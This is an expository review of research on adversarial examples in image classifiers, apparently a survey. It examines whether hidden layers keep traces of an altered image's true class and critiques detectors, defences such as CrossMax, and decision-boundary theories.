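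There is also some visual evidence. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to redraw ImageNet pictures from their logits alone, then gave it the logits of pictures altered with a one-step attack. With logits from an adversarially trained ResNet-152, the redrawn pictures kept most of their shapes and visual elements even though the predicted label was wrong. The results were worse for an ordinarily trained ResNet-152. One redrawn fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

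Teterwak and colleagues picked images for which the attack had worked on both networks, and they didn't measure how often someone could name the true class from the redrawn picture, so we can't compare their result with the label-only baseline. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the generator learned from the logits of unaltered images. It may draw badly when given an unusual combination of logits, even if they still contain the information it needs.

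### Reading every layer at once

Gebhart and Schrater (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks*, used much more of the network. They treated it as a graph in which every unit is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs, and each connection is an edge. The strength of an edge from unit $u$ to unit $v$ depends on the image:

$$\phi(u,v) = |w_{u \to v}\, h_u|$$

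where $h_u$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{u \to v}$ is the weight of the connection. An edge is strong when an active unit has a large influence, positive or negative, on a unit in the next layer.

The method then builds the graph up from nothing, adding edges from strongest to weakest. The graph starts as many small pieces, which merge as more edges are added. The method records when each piece appears and when it merges into another, and gives more weight to pieces that last longer. Mathematicians call this kind of record persistent homology. Each image ends up with its own set of edges, weighted by how long their pieces lasted.

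Gebhart and Schrater trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on these sets of edges from unaltered images and the images' true labels. They then tested it on altered images that the network had misclassified. It recovered the true class for 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and on whether the images came from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothes instead of digits.

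It is hard to say how demanding this test was, because the table of recovery rates doesn't name the attack. The text describes Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD with a limit of 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about a quarter of one brightness level and roughly thirty times smaller than the usual 8/255. The stated step size of 0.01 is also odd, because it is ten times the limit and a single step would reach it. If the limit was that small, PGD could probably fool the network only on images that were already very close to a decision boundary, and those should be the easiest to recover.

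Gebhart and Schrater don't report a label-only baseline. Their classifier can't have learned which wrong labels come from which true classes, because it wasn't trained on any altered images. Following the network's output would also have lowered its accuracy, since that output was wrong for every test image. Li and colleagues' label-only method recovered the true class 40% of the time on MNIST, though against a different attack, so Gebhart and Schrater's rate of 70% to 83% is probably higher than a label-only baseline would reach.

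The bigger problem is that the graph includes the pixels. An altered 7 still looks like a 7, and the strength of an edge that starts at a pixel depends directly on that pixel's brightness. In the simplest network that Gebhart and Schrater describe, which has 784 inputs followed by layers of 256, 50 and 10 units, 94% of the edges start at a pixel. The classifier may have recovered the digit largely from the picture itself, so we can't tell from its success how strong a trace, if any, remains in the last layer.

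The same problem affects their finding that the edges an alteration added to the graph did not match the edges typical of the target class. A graph that covers every layer could easily fail to show a change that happens mostly near the end, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the grouping by predicted class in the last hidden layer.

A version of the graph without the pixels and early layers would be more informative, at least for small networks. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that the method does not apply to larger ones, because the amount of computation grows with the number of units and edges, which is very large even in small networks such as LeNet.

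### Adding noise to the altered image

The method with the highest recovery rates runs the network again on noisy copies of the altered image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, reasoned that an ordinary attack finds a change finely tuned to one image, so random noise should partly undo it. They also found that the distance from an image altered within the 8/255 limit to its original was about 7.5% of its distance to the nearest other image in the data. If noise does disturb the attack, the prediction would naturally return to the original class.

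Let $c$ be the predicted class and $k$ some other class, and let $d_k(x) = z_k(x) - z_c(x)$ be the difference between their logits. This difference is negative, because $c$ has the highest logit. The test adds random noise $\eta$ to the image and measures how much the difference changes:

$$s_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\frac{d_k(x+\eta) - d_k(x) - \mu_{c,k}}{\sigma_{c,k}}\right]$$

The values $\mu_{c,k}$ and $\sigma_{c,k}$ are the average and standard deviation of the same change in unaltered images of class $c$. They account for the small drop in the network's confidence that noise causes for any image. The test flags an image as altered if $s_k$ is above a set threshold for some class $k$, and the simplest guess for the true class is the one whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

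For the altered dog, the difference between the dog and cat scores is 7 − 8.4 = −1.4. Suppose that with noise the scores average 7.3 for dog and 7.6 for cat, so the difference rises by 1.1 to −0.3. If the difference rises by an average of 0.1 for real cats, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $s_\text{dog}$ is (1.1 − 0.1)/0.2 = 5, which is far outside the normal range. The network still outputs "cat" for the noisy copies, but the unusually large rise is evidence that the true class is "dog".

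When Roth and colleagues added noise to altered images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other alternative to the predicted class. It never became the highest, so adding noise and reading off the new label would not, in general, have recovered the true class.

To get a better guess, they trained a small classifier for each predicted class, which takes the scores $s_k$ of all the other classes as input and outputs the true class. They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255. The correction raised accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7% for a wide ResNet, from 3.9% to 89.5% for a seven-layer network, and from 14.5% to 67.6% for a weaker four-layer network. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed for the first two and dropped by 2.5 points for the third.

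Roth and colleagues don't report how often the true class could be guessed from the wrong label alone. That baseline matters more here than it did for the graph method, because they trained a separate small classifier on altered images for each wrong label, and these classifiers could have learned that guess without using the noise. But the label alone could explain the 92.7% result only if almost every image labelled "cat" came from a single true class, and likewise for nearly all the other labels. An untargeted attack is very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the noise scores almost certainly add a lot. The evidence is weaker for the four-layer network, where the correction found the true class for at least 62% of the images on which the attack had fooled the network.

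The correction also worked on attacks it was not trained on. On the seven-layer network, it reached 77.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 92.9% against a version of PGD that limits the overall length of the change.

The method recovers the true class from how the features move under noise, so the 92.7% figure does not show that the last-layer features of the altered image contain the true class that often. Each noisy copy is a new picture that goes through the whole network, and it still shows a dog. Noise damages the finely tuned change more than it damages the dog, so the network's response to the copies shifts back a little towards "dog". This would happen even if the altered image's features without noise were identical to those of a real cat.

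### Attacks that remove the pull towards the true class

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise. This attacker runs PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies, so that the altered image still fools the network when noise is added. The corrected accuracy fell to about 56% on all three networks. The researchers still considered this remarkably high, but stronger attacks soon followed.

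Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explained in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* why the first attempt fell short. An image can score high on the noise test for two reasons. It may lie so close to a boundary that noise often changes the label, which is typical of attacks that look for the smallest possible change. Or the network may be far too confident about the wrong class, as after PGD, and noise then sharply lowers that confidence. Averaging over noisy copies deals with only the first problem.

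Untargeted PGD works by lowering the probability of the true class, so it may leave the "dog" logit unusually low compared with the "cat" logit. When noise disturbs the attack, the "dog" logit then has the most room to rise. Some of the signal in the noise test may therefore come from how PGD works, rather than from dog features that survived the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues' own attack takes an unaltered image from the target class and changes the dog picture until its logits match that image's. The altered picture is neither too close to the boundary nor classified with too much confidence. On the wide ResNet, with a limit of 8/255, the attack fooled the network every time, and the test caught only 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also matched the logits under noise, the test caught none.

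Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. Their attack aims at the average logits of the target class, with and without noise, instead of the logits of a single image. On a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, the noise test caught more than 98% of ordinary targeted attacks at most noise levels. It wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered images, but caught at most 2.2% of the new attacks.

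They also measured how noise changes the class probabilities. For images from the ordinary attack, the true class became the most likely one over a range of noise levels. Roth and colleagues never observed this, but they used a different network and attack. For images from the new attack, the true class was not the most likely at any noise level. Noise no longer shifted the prediction towards the true class, although the images still looked unchanged to a person.

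So the pull is a property of the usual attacks, and an attacker can fool the network without it. It is less clear whether the trace in the last-layer features also disappears. If every altered image had exactly the average logits of its target class, the logits would contain nothing about the true class beyond the label. Hosseini and colleagues didn't quite achieve this, since a detector they trained on the new images could use the logits to tell 62.7% of them from unaltered ones, again with 5% false alarms. A further attack aimed at that detector reduced the figure to 1.7%.

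These detectors only classified images as altered or unaltered, which is easier than identifying what an altered image originally showed. Neither paper includes a decoder trained to recover the true class after such an attack. The last-layer features have more dimensions than the ten logits, so two images can have the same logits but different features. Adversarially trained networks may be different because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, it is hard to make an altered image match the logits of another class in those networks.

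## What the earlier layers still register

A method that uses the whole network can recover the true class without showing which layers retain it, so researchers test one layer at a time. They record the layer's activations for unaltered images, fit a simple classifier that predicts the class from those activations, and then apply it to altered images. If the classifier for the tenth layer still outputs "dog" for an altered image of a dog, that layer's activations still resemble those for unaltered dog images, at least by that classifier's measure.

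The classifier is usually a nearest-neighbour rule or a linear probe. A nearest-neighbour rule gives a new image the most common class among the clean images with the closest activations. A linear probe scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations, as the network's own final layer does. Neither learns from altered images here, so the wrong label alone is unlikely to explain a high score.

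### Labels that change on the way through the network

Katzir and Elovici (2018) stated the idea early, in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*. They expected an altered image to lie near its true class in the first layers, because its pixels have hardly changed, and near the target class in the last layers, because the attack worked. They built a detector based on this expected shift.

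At each layer, the detector reduces the activations to at most 100 numbers with PCA and labels the image by its five nearest neighbours. An image thus receives a sequence of labels, one per layer. A clean dog might get "frog, deer, dog" and then "dog" all the way to the end. For clean images, Katzir and Elovici estimated the probability $P_i$ that the label changes on reaching layer $i$. They then scored each new image by how likely its pattern of changes was:

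$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{label changes}} \log P_i \;+ \sum_{i\,:\,\text{label stays}} \log (1-P_i)$$

Suppose the label changes for 40% of clean images at an early layer and for 1% at a late one. A change at the early layer lowers the score by 0.9, and a change at the late layer lowers it by 4.6. An image whose label changes at a late layer therefore gets a very low score, and the detector flags it.

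The detector was tested against Carlini and Wagner's attack with randomly chosen targets. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The reported AUC was 0.91 for a six-layer MNIST network and 0.92 for a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, or 0.95 counting only images that the CIFAR-10 network classified correctly.

These results fit a shift from the true class to the target class, but they don't demonstrate one, because the score counts how often the label changes and ignores which classes are involved. On CIFAR-10, the labels of altered images changed more often than those of clean images through most of the network. A single late change from "dog" to "cat" would not produce that pattern, which means many of the labels must have changed repeatedly in the intermediate layers.

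Clean images that the network got wrong also changed labels often, particularly in the last ten layers. The network misclassified 6.3% of all images but 30% to 40% of the clean images that set off a false alarm. Late label changes may partly reflect how difficult an image is for the network, attacked or not.

### Linear probes in a deep network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested more directly which class each layer registers. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet152 further on CIFAR-10, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to every layer in one pass through the training data. They altered 128 images, within the usual limit of 8/255, to make the network output a chosen wrong class, without taking the probes into account.

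On clean images, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. On altered images, they were only slightly less accurate than on clean ones until the last few layers, where their accuracy collapsed. The probability they gave to the target class also stayed low until those layers. For most of the network, then, the probes detected a dog rather than a mix of dog and cat.

How long "dog" lasts is more surprising than its presence in the first few layers, because Su and colleagues' nearest-mean rule found the true class for only about 40% of altered images in early layers and for fewer in later ones. Unlike that rule, a linear probe can give more weight to the activations that best separate the classes. The two methods were also used on different networks.

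*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a workshop abstract on the same kind of network, slightly overstates the case in its title. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's, so if the last layer outputs "cat", the activations in every earlier layer already contain whatever the later layers turn into "cat", even though the probe doesn't respond to it.

Suppose the alteration moves a middle layer's activations by one unit in some direction, and the later layers multiply movement in that direction by twenty. If the probe at the middle layer scores "dog" eight points above "cat" and gives that direction little weight, its scores hardly change, but the final output can still flip. The probes show that the evidence for "dog" is still present and easy to read, and that the early evidence for "cat" is either small or in a form that a probe fitted on clean images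 does not detect.

For the same reason, these probes can't show whether the last-layer features keep a trace of the true class. A linear probe fitted to those features on clean images is practically a copy of the network's own final layer, so it will output "cat" whether or not a trace of "dog" remains. To find out, researchers would have to fit the probe on altered images and compare it with the label-only baseline.

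Probes can also detect properties simpler than the class, such as colour or shape. Small, preliminary experiments tested such probes on a fruit and vegetable classifier built on the image half of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. When an attack made the classifier label a lemon as a tomato, the output of the round-shape probe rose in a late layer and that of the oval-shape probe fell. The round-shape probe's output hardly changed in the first and middle layers. But roundness was harder to detect in the early layers even in ordinary pictures, so this is weak evidence that those layers still register the lemon's shape. When an attack changed the label from lemon to banana, the output of the "yellow" probe stayed the same throughout, as we might expect because both fruits are yellow.

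### Where the network makes use of the change

A probe shows what information someone can read from a layer, but the network may not use that information. Activation patching tests what the network uses. The researcher runs the network on the clean image and saves its activations, then runs it on the altered image with one unit's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the output moves back towards the original class, that unit was carrying part of the attack's effect.

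Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student paper from Stanford, did this for 256 ImageNet photographs and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. Their units were whole filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the picture. They measured the share of the damage that a patch repairs:

$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{altered}}}$$

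Here $d$ is the logit of the original class minus the logit of the wrong class. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. In the earlier dog example, $d$ was 9 − 4 = 5 for the clean image and 7 − 8.4 = −1.4 for the altered one. A patch effect of 0.2 would bring $d$ to −1.4 + 0.2 × 6.4 = −0.12, and the network would still narrowly output "cat".

Rathi and Yu found an average effect of about that size for each image's best single filter. GoogLeNet has 57 convolutional layers, and the best filter was in layer 32 or later for 254 of the 256 images, and in the final 15 layers for 161 of them. "Late" here therefore means mostly the second half of the network. Patching small groups of connected filters, usually two or three, raised the average effect to 0.26.

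They infer that GoogLeNet processes clean and altered images similarly in its early layers. This agrees with the probes, but patching single filters would tend to show larger effects in late layers anyway. When one early filter is restored, the other filters in that layer still carry the alteration, and later layers can use them to produce the same wrong answer. A late filter has fewer layers after it and affects the logits more directly. Patching an entire early layer wouldn't help either, because if everything in the network passes through that layer, the patch would always restore the clean output.

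The best filter varied from image to image, with 184 different best filters across the 256 images. When Rathi and Yu attacked one image with 256 different targets, they found 54 best filters, and when they attacked 256 images with the same target, they found 87. So the best filter depends on both the original image and the target class. We would expect this if the late layers still process some of the original image, although a patch effect does not measure how well anyone could decode the true class.

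The attack was also fairly weak. It took ten steps of 0.001, so no pixel value could change by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. A stronger attack might disrupt different layers.

### Detecting disagreement between layers

If an altered dog image still produces dog-like activations in the middle layers but cat-like ones in the last layer, a detector could look for the mismatch. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) assume that an attack changes the activations sharply at a few layers and only slightly at the rest. One part of their detector uses small networks, trained only on clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. For the altered dog image, the reconstruction starts from cat-like features, so it should match the actual, dog-like activations of the middle layers badly. A second part slightly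 transforms the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers.

On a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction part alone reached an AUC of 0.97 against PGD and above 0.999 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The combined detector scored above 0.99 against both. The reconstruction errors show only that the layers don't match in the usual way. They don't identify the true class, so they support the probe results only indirectly.

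Yun and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that PGD mainly affects the logits and barely disturbs the hidden layers, because its reconstruction errors formed a fairly smooth curve across layers, like the curve for clean images. Pócoš and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they counted neighbours, since PGD moved images furthest into the wrong class before the logits. The reconstruction part of Yun and colleagues' detector also uses only hidden layers, and it could not have separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.97 if those layers had hardly changed. The smooth curve may instead mean that PGD spreads its changes over many layers.

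Older detectors based on nearest neighbours did badly in the same comparison. Two of them scored 0.51 and 0.55 against PGD on CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing. Katzir and Elovici's detector was not among them and uses neighbours differently, but its good results on one attack and two networks may not carry over to others.

All these scores come from attacks that don't account for the detector. Yun and colleagues also tested an attack designed to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. With a limit of 0.01 on the change to the image, the defence held for 75.4% of images when the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. At 8/255, about three times larger, it held for only 33.7%, though that was still better than the other detectors in their comparison.

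### Attacks aimed at a chosen layer

An attacker can also target a hidden layer directly, by choosing a change to the image that makes that layer's probe wrong. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this at several depths of their ResNet152, using 512 images, and the attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero each time, from the first layer to the last. So no layer resists an attack on its own probe, and the middle layers were robust in the earlier experiment because the attack was aimed elsewhere.

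They were surprised by how little the damage spread. Attacks on early layers mostly confused the early probes and left the middle and late ones working. Likewise, attacks on middle or late layers mostly confused the probes at those layers. They describe the network as falling roughly into three parts, where an attack on one does not usually transfer to the others.

Yu, Gao and Xu report the opposite in *LAFEAT*. They trained a classifier on the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained WideResNet, a network with more channels per layer than a standard ResNet, and ran ten steps of PGD against that classifier. They then plotted the 32 most active channels for CIFAR-10 airplanes at six depths, from the first convolutional layer to the 31st. The attack scrambled features across the whole network, more so in deeper layers, and the final output was wrong.

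The results conflict partly because the two groups measured different things. Channel activations can change a great deal while a linear probe still picks the right class, so scrambled channels in one network don't contradict accurate probes in another. The findings on wrong final outputs do conflict, though. After an attack on the middle layers, the late layers mostly kept working in the ResNet152 but not in the WideResNet.

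ResNet152 is much deeper than the WideResNet and had trained on ImageNet before CIFAR-10, and these differences could matter. The attached classifiers may matter too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes had a separate weight for each channel at each position in the image, while Yu and colleagues' diagram of their method includes a pooling step that summarises each channel over many positions before the classifier.

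An attack on an unpooled probe can succeed by changing fine local details that don't affect the later layers. To fool a pooled classifier, the attacker has to change how strongly a channel responds overall, and later layers are more likely to pass that change on. This is a guess. Attacking both kinds of classifier at the same layer of the same network would test it.

Yu and colleagues also attacked seven networks that other researchers had trained to resist PGD. They targeted one residual block (a small group of layers) at a time, using 100 steps. Attacks on early blocks often made the final output wrong, even though these networks had resisted PGD attacks on the output well. Defended networks may behave differently from ordinary ones, but the result shows that disrupting an early layer can affect the final output. Whether the effects stay within the targeted layers depends on the network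 and on what the attacker tries to change.

### A defence built on the middle layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the disagreement between layers as a defence. If an ordinary attack fools only the last few layers, the others could outvote them. The simplest vote averages the logits from all the probes, but then an extremely confident wrong prediction from one layer can decide the result. Their alternative, CrossMax, limits the influence of any single layer.

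Suppose three layers give dog and cat the scores (6, 2), (5, 3) and (1, 20), and the attack has fooled only the last layer. The average scores are 4 for dog and 8.3 for cat, so averaging gives "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from both of its scores, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−19, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes the middle value for each class, which is 0 for dog and −2 for cat, so the vote is now "dog". With many layers, the published method uses the third-highest value instead of the middle one.

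They first tried this on the ordinary ResNet152 and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits the picture into patches and processes them together. Each had a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 at every layer. With CrossMax, both still classified some altered images correctly at a limit of 5/255, while the last layer alone had lost nearly all accuracy by about 3/255. This is the only result for the transformer, as the experiments that track the true class from layer to layer cover only ResNet152.

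The full defence also changes the input, giving the network four copies of the picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and report about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, where ordinary networks fall to about zero. They had not trained the network on adversarial images.

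Much of that 72% can be reached without the middle layers. On 128 test images, the input changes alone gave 41%, and adding the middle layers' votes gave 53%. Combining three saved versions of the network from the same training run, without the middle layers, gave 68%. The 72% came from three separately trained networks that did use their middle layers, a difference of only five images. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, the middle layers seemed to help more, raising accuracy from 25% to 46%.

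Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that most of this robustness was not real. Using the public code, which trains a smaller version of the defence, they first reproduced robust accuracies of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack. Under a stronger evaluation with the same perturbation limit, accuracy fell to 11% and 14%.

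Gradient masking made the original figure so high. Strong attacks such as those in AutoAttack mostly follow the gradient, and the defence's random changes and CrossMax step made the gradient a poor guide to where the network fails. An attack can then miss a nearby adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues checked this by modifying the classifier so that every test image had an adversarial example within the limit. The original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images. The 72% therefore reflects AutoAttack's failures as well as a larger combination of networks than Zhang and colleagues could test.

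Their evaluation also had an error at first. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the code let some changes reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the limit. That is true in the sense that an undefended network would be close to zero, but both figures are still far below 62%.

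The collapse does not prove that the attacker erased the true class from the middle layers. An attacker only has to change the result of the combined vote to beat the defence, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many individual layers still favoured the true class afterwards. The classifiers in the vote are also linear, and a decoder trained on these altered images might still detect the dog when they fail to.

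But the result explains why the early evidence survives ordinary attacks. PGD's loss depends only on the final output, so it doesn't penalize evidence of the dog in the middle layers once the output is "cat". An attacker who also targets those layers' classifiers can usually make them wrong too, without changing the picture any more.

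## The decision-boundary explanation and what it predicts

According to the decision-boundary account, an attack does little more than push an image across a boundary that was already close. A three-class example is the simplest way to see whether this could produce both the clustering by predicted class and the traces of the true class, because images with the same wrong label can then come from two true classes.

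### Three classes on a triangle

As an illustration, suppose a network has three classes, A, B and C, and its features have collapsed completely, so that every ordinary image sits exactly on its class mean. The three means are each at distance one from their common centre, 120 degrees apart, so they form an equilateral triangle with sides of √3, or about 1.73.

An attack now moves images from A and from C a fraction $t$ of the way towards B:

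$$a(t) = A + t(B-A), \qquad c(t) = C + t(B-C)$$

When we subtract one from the other, B cancels out:

$$\|a(t)-c(t)\| = |1-t|\,\|A-C\| = |1-t|\sqrt{3}$$

The table also gives the class scores, which in a collapsed network are proportional to the dot products of the features with the three arrows.

| Fraction $t$ | Distance between former As and former Cs | Score for B | Score for the true class | Score for the remaining class |
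|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (boundary) | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.5 |
| 1 (at B) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 (overshoot) | 0.87 | 1.75 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

Every image past $t = 0.5$ gets the label B, so the images group by predicted class. Within that group, the former As and former Cs sit at two separate points, except at $t = 1$, where the points coincide. Sub-clusters can therefore appear even if the attack added no feature of B to the image. The pixel change could be a meaningless pattern that happens to push this one network's features towards B.

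Because real features are scattered around their means, the true class can be decodable even when the examples don't form separate sub-clusters. If the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, the best possible guess would identify the true class of an example at the boundary about 98% of the time. At $t = 0.9$ it would still be right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but the two groups would have merged into a single hump. With this much scatter, there are two humps only when $t$ is below about 0.77 or above about 1.23.

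Overshooting also makes the groups swap sides. Past B, the former As lie where we would expect former Cs after a weaker attack, and the true class drops from second place in the scores to last. A probe trained on weak attacks would therefore tend to be wrong on strong ones. Steinberg and Munro's airplanes moved from one side of the ship cluster to the other when the attack had more steps. That would fit such a swap, although positions on a two-dimensional map are weak evidence.

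The same reasoning applies with ten classes, where the means are 1.49 apart instead of 1.73. Images from the other nine classes form a smaller copy of the arrangement of their class means. This copy shrinks to a point at B and reappears upside down on the far side.

The predicted strength of the trace therefore depends on where real attacks stop. Roth and colleagues followed the straight line from each original image to its PGD-altered version and found that the true and wrong classes tied 43% of the way along, on average, and that the features moved at a nearly constant rate in the relevant direction over much of the line. If the rate were constant all the way, the end of the line would correspond to $t = 0.5/0.43$, or about 1.16, where the two groups in the triangle are only 0.28 apart. This conversion is rough because their network had not collapsed, but it suggests that PGD may stop close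 to where the triangle predicts the weakest trace.

### How much room the last layer leaves

In the triangle, the features have only two dimensions, so the scores determine an image's position completely. A ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features and, on CIFAR-10, only ten logits. The output probabilities depend on the differences between logits, and ten logits have nine independent differences. Each one is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

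$$z_j - z_k = (w_j - w_k)\cdot h + (b_j - b_k)$$

Moving the features at right angles to all the vectors $w_j - w_k$ changes none of the differences between class scores. Those vectors span at most nine directions, which leaves at least 512 − 9 = 503 along which the features can move without affecting the output. An altered image of a dog could have exactly the same ten probabilities as a real image of a cat and still differ from it along any of those 503 directions.

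Roth and colleagues show that an attacker who could edit the features directly would have no reason to change them along the 503 directions. We can split any change to the features into a part along $w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog}$ and a part at right angles to it. The second part doesn't change the difference between the two scores, so the most efficient attack leaves it out, and the original dog image's components along the 503 directions would stay the same. A real attacker can edit only pixels, and can at best approximate this attack.

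The count shows only that the 503 directions could contain a trace of the true class. In a fully collapsed network they contain no information about the class, because all the class means lie within the other nine directions and every image's features equal its class mean. The trace in the triangle example was entirely in the scores. A trace outside the scores requires features that have not fully collapsed, such as those of test images.

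### Why a boundary might lie close to every image

So far we have assumed that a tiny change in the pixels can move the features a long way. Tanay and Griffin explain this with a tilted decision boundary. Suppose two numbers describe each image. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is 0 for both. If a classifier outputs "dog" whenever the first number is positive, an attacker must change that number by at least 1 to fool it. Another classifier adds ten times the second number to the first and outputs "dog" if the sum is positive. It is just as accurate on ordinary images, but a dog is now only 0.1 from the boundary. An attacker can cross it by changing only the second number, which doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

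In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) developed this into an account of curved boundaries and how training forms them. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. For simplicity, they consider two classes.

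At the start of training, the boundary lies in a random position. A fast "clinging" phase pulls it close to the whole surface, then a slower "dimpling" phase makes shallow dents in the boundary so that it passes just below the dogs and just above the cats. Shallow dents are enough if the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the surface, and Shamir and colleagues claim that training produces this steepness. But steep scores also mean that a very short step off the surface changes the label. The altered dog then lands among what they call pseudo-images, which the network labels "cat" although they look nothing like cats. This would also explain why the changes usually look like noise.

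Some of their evidence comes from small networks trained on points along a line or on a plane, where the boundary visibly moves close to the points and then bends. They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling, as the two-phase explanation predicts.

Shamir and colleagues had to approximate the surface for natural images, so they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They treated the directions in which the rebuilt image could vary as the directions along the surface. They then compared ordinary PGD with versions that could move only along the surface or only off it. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.30 with ordinary PGD, 0.305 when moving only off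 the surface, and 1.87 when moving only along it.

Most of the difference could come from the number of dimensions, so it may be weaker support than it looks. The CIFAR-10 surface had 128 dimensions out of 3,072. If the network's most sensitive direction were unrelated to the surface, and the scores changed at a steady rate, an attack confined to those 128 dimensions would still need a change about √(3,072/128) = 4.9 times as long as an unrestricted attack would. The table compares the ratio calculated this way with the measured ratio for each dataset.

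| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface, out of all pixel values | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Extra length expected if the sensitive direction were random | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |
| Extra length measured | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the surface than chance would predict, while the other two were more sensitive along it. Shamir and colleagues also measured the angle of ordinary PGD changes and got the same result. They suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already classify its images.

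The approximation is also coarse. For CIFAR-10, it covered only airplanes and cars. The rebuilt images were an average distance of 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the length of the change that fools the network. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) argues that the idea is so hard to test on natural images that researchers need artificial datasets, and notes that defences built on it have a poor record.

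Adversarial examples also exist on the surface. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks confined approximately to the surface succeeded more often than attacks off it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) concludes from earlier on-surface examples that leaving the surface can't be the full explanation. Shamir and colleagues can accept such examples, since their own restricted attack found some. The higher success rates in the 2022 paper are harder to fit into their model, although that paper approximated the surface differently.

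The claim that training creates the steepness has a further problem. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that small networks trained on data from a flat surface have adversarial changes perpendicular to it. But each training step changes the first-layer weights by a multiple of the input, and the inputs have no component off the surface. The perpendicular part of those weights therefore stays at its random starting value, unless something else shrinks it. This suggests that the steepness is partly left over from the start of training. Consistent with this, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights provably make the network more robust off the surface. Whether these results hold for curved surfaces and deeper networks remains an open question.

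More recent measurements support a boundary that is close in many directions, but its shape is more complicated than a single dented sheet. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and looked for the shortest change to each that reached a boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and in the ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth change was hard to see. If an image's boundaries with the nine other classes were flat, the search would run out after nine directions, so the boundaries must bend around the image or have several separate pieces nearby.

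### Boundaries that depend on features

In the tilted-boundary example, the second number contained no information about the class. If it had been slightly higher for dogs than for cats, the same classifier would have been using a non-robust feature. So the two accounts differ on whether the directions a network is sensitive to carry information about the class in ordinary images.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, argue that a network's decision boundary lies closer to the data along directions that separate the classes. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when the search could use any combination of the other 99.

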